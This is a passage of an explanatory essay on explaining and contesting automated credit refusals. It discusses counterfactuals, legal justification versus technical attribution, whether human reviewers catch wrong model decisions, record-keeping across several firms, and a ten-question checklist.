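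A counterfactual can also show someone which outside fact to bring up. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. Likewise, an applicant who learns that the decision depended on month 3 knows to look for the rejected transfer.

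Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Many can be true of the same decision, and a lender can choose to give the one least damaging to itself. A model might also discriminate only against a combination of characteristics, so that changing an applicant's race or sex alone makes no difference but changing both does. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are seven combinations to check for three characteristics and 31 for five.

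Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose which changes to test, over several queries. The number of queries has to be limited because outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Applicants may not know what to ask, so the proposal also includes case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge, and public summaries of which inputs matter most to the model. This requires much more than adding a sentence to a letter. A counterfactual about month 2 would not reveal a wrong entry in month 3. For data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the simpler step of asking applicants to confirm their records.

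### Explaining the calculation or justifying the decision

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) objects that the discussion is too technical. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can formally comply with the law while telling customers nothing they can use. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard.

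For the example account, the lender would have to state which payments it considered, why they are relevant to repayment, which lending policy it applied, and how that policy leads to a refusal. The applicant could then dispute the reasoning, for instance by arguing that two missed payments shouldn't outweigh two later months of steady income. An attribution of −0.8 for month 3 doesn't give them any reasoning to dispute. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that contestation requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it gave a refused credit card applicant only general information about its scoring.

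Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. But a lender's persuasive account of sound lending principles could easily hide that the model refused the application for some other reason. A justification is therefore worth having only alongside a faithful explanation, so that the applicant can compare the two. If the justification is based on missed payments but the attribution points to the applicant's postcode, the applicant has strong grounds to contest the decision.

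Other work also finds a gap between the law and explanation methods. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Fresz and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of the fields of law they examined. State and colleagues couldn't conclude from the legal experts' answers that any single method they tested complies with the GDPR.

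*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match what the AI Act requires. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but it can't establish that a particular applicant has grounds for a challenge. The paper notes that legal explanations can be addressed to an "average" customer, and Yaojun's case shows that such an explanation may be of little help to someone unusual. Günther and colleagues add that if a model is complicated enough, an explanation may not let the reader conclude anything about other cases.

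### Whether reviewers notice wrong decisions

A right to human review does little to protect people if the reviewer accepts whatever the model recommends. Experiments suggest that explanations can make this worse. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and co-authors had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

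In another 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy from Shapley values.

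Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors found in 2023 that people solving mazes relied less on wrong AI advice when the explanation made the advice much easier to check. This favours showing a loan reviewer the recorded missed payment next to the bank statement rather than a chart with forty bars. However, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that tailoring explanations to the reader may steer people's decisions as well as help them understand.

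These experiments tested people who judge cases, not refused applicants checking their own files. Applicants have a stronger reason to look for mistakes and know facts that no reviewer does, so they may well be better at finding wrong data, though they are unlikely to be better at finding faults in a model.

A lender can test its reviewers by taking 100 old refusals, inserting into 20 of the files a mistake that should lead a reviewer to reverse the decision, and mixing them with the rest. If reviewers catch only 6 of the 20, the review process isn't working. The lender must also count how many of the other 80 they reverse without good reason, since a reviewer who approves everyone would catch all 20. Reviewers should write down a provisional decision before they see the score.

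### Reconstructing a decision made by several firms

A refusal can involve a bank that reports payments, a credit bureau, a model supplier, the lender and a company that writes the letters. Górski notes that firms that share responsibility may not know how the system works outside their own part. An applicant who disputes month 3 could then ask each firm in turn and find that none can answer.

| Firm | What it should keep | What this can settle |
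|---|---|---|
| Reporting bank | Original payment entries, dates and later corrections | Whether the applicant paid in month 3 |
| Credit bureau | The data exactly as sent, and how it matched them to the applicant | Whether the lender received someone else's record |
| Model supplier | The exact model version, the code that prepares the data, and a way to run both | Whether the same record still scores 0.072 |
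| Lender | The score received, the cut-off and policy in force, and staff notes | Who decided, and on what basis |
| Letter writer | The attribution, its baseline and the letter as sent | Whether the reasons match the calculation |

The model version matters as much as the data. If the supplier had changed the factor from 0.3 to 0.8 the day before the application, the same four payments would have scored 0.637 under the old version, enough for approval. All the firms should attach the same application number and the time to their records, or nobody will be able to match them later.

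The records must also be kept long enough for a person to contest the decision. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. These records are of little use if the supplier has deleted the model by the time the person contests the decision.

### A checklist for a finished explanation

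Someone who wasn't involved in the decision should go through these questions with a real refusal letter and the file behind it. The questions about data, review and records take priority over refining the attribution method, because without satisfactory answers to them the applicant has nowhere to take a complaint, even if the attribution is perfect.

1. Can the applicant see every recorded fact the system used about them, with its source and date, and find out how to correct it?
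2. Does changing each cited reason and rerunning the model have the effect that the letter implies?
3. Does the letter cover everything that made a real difference, including events that only changed how much the model remembered?
4. Does the lender explain why the cited facts are relevant to repayment, and does that justification match the attribution?
5. Can the applicant test changes of their own choosing, with help if they need it?
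6. Has the lender checked whether equally accurate models would have approved this person, and does disagreement lead to a review?
7. Can the applicant submit facts the model didn't consider, and must someone respond to them?
8. Does the reviewer have the time, information and authority to reverse the decision, and has the lender tested whether reviewers catch mistakes?
9. Does the letter keep advice about reapplying separate from the right to challenge, so that following the advice doesn't look like accepting the refusal?
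10. Can an outsider reproduce the score, the decision and the stated reasons from the saved records of all the firms involved?
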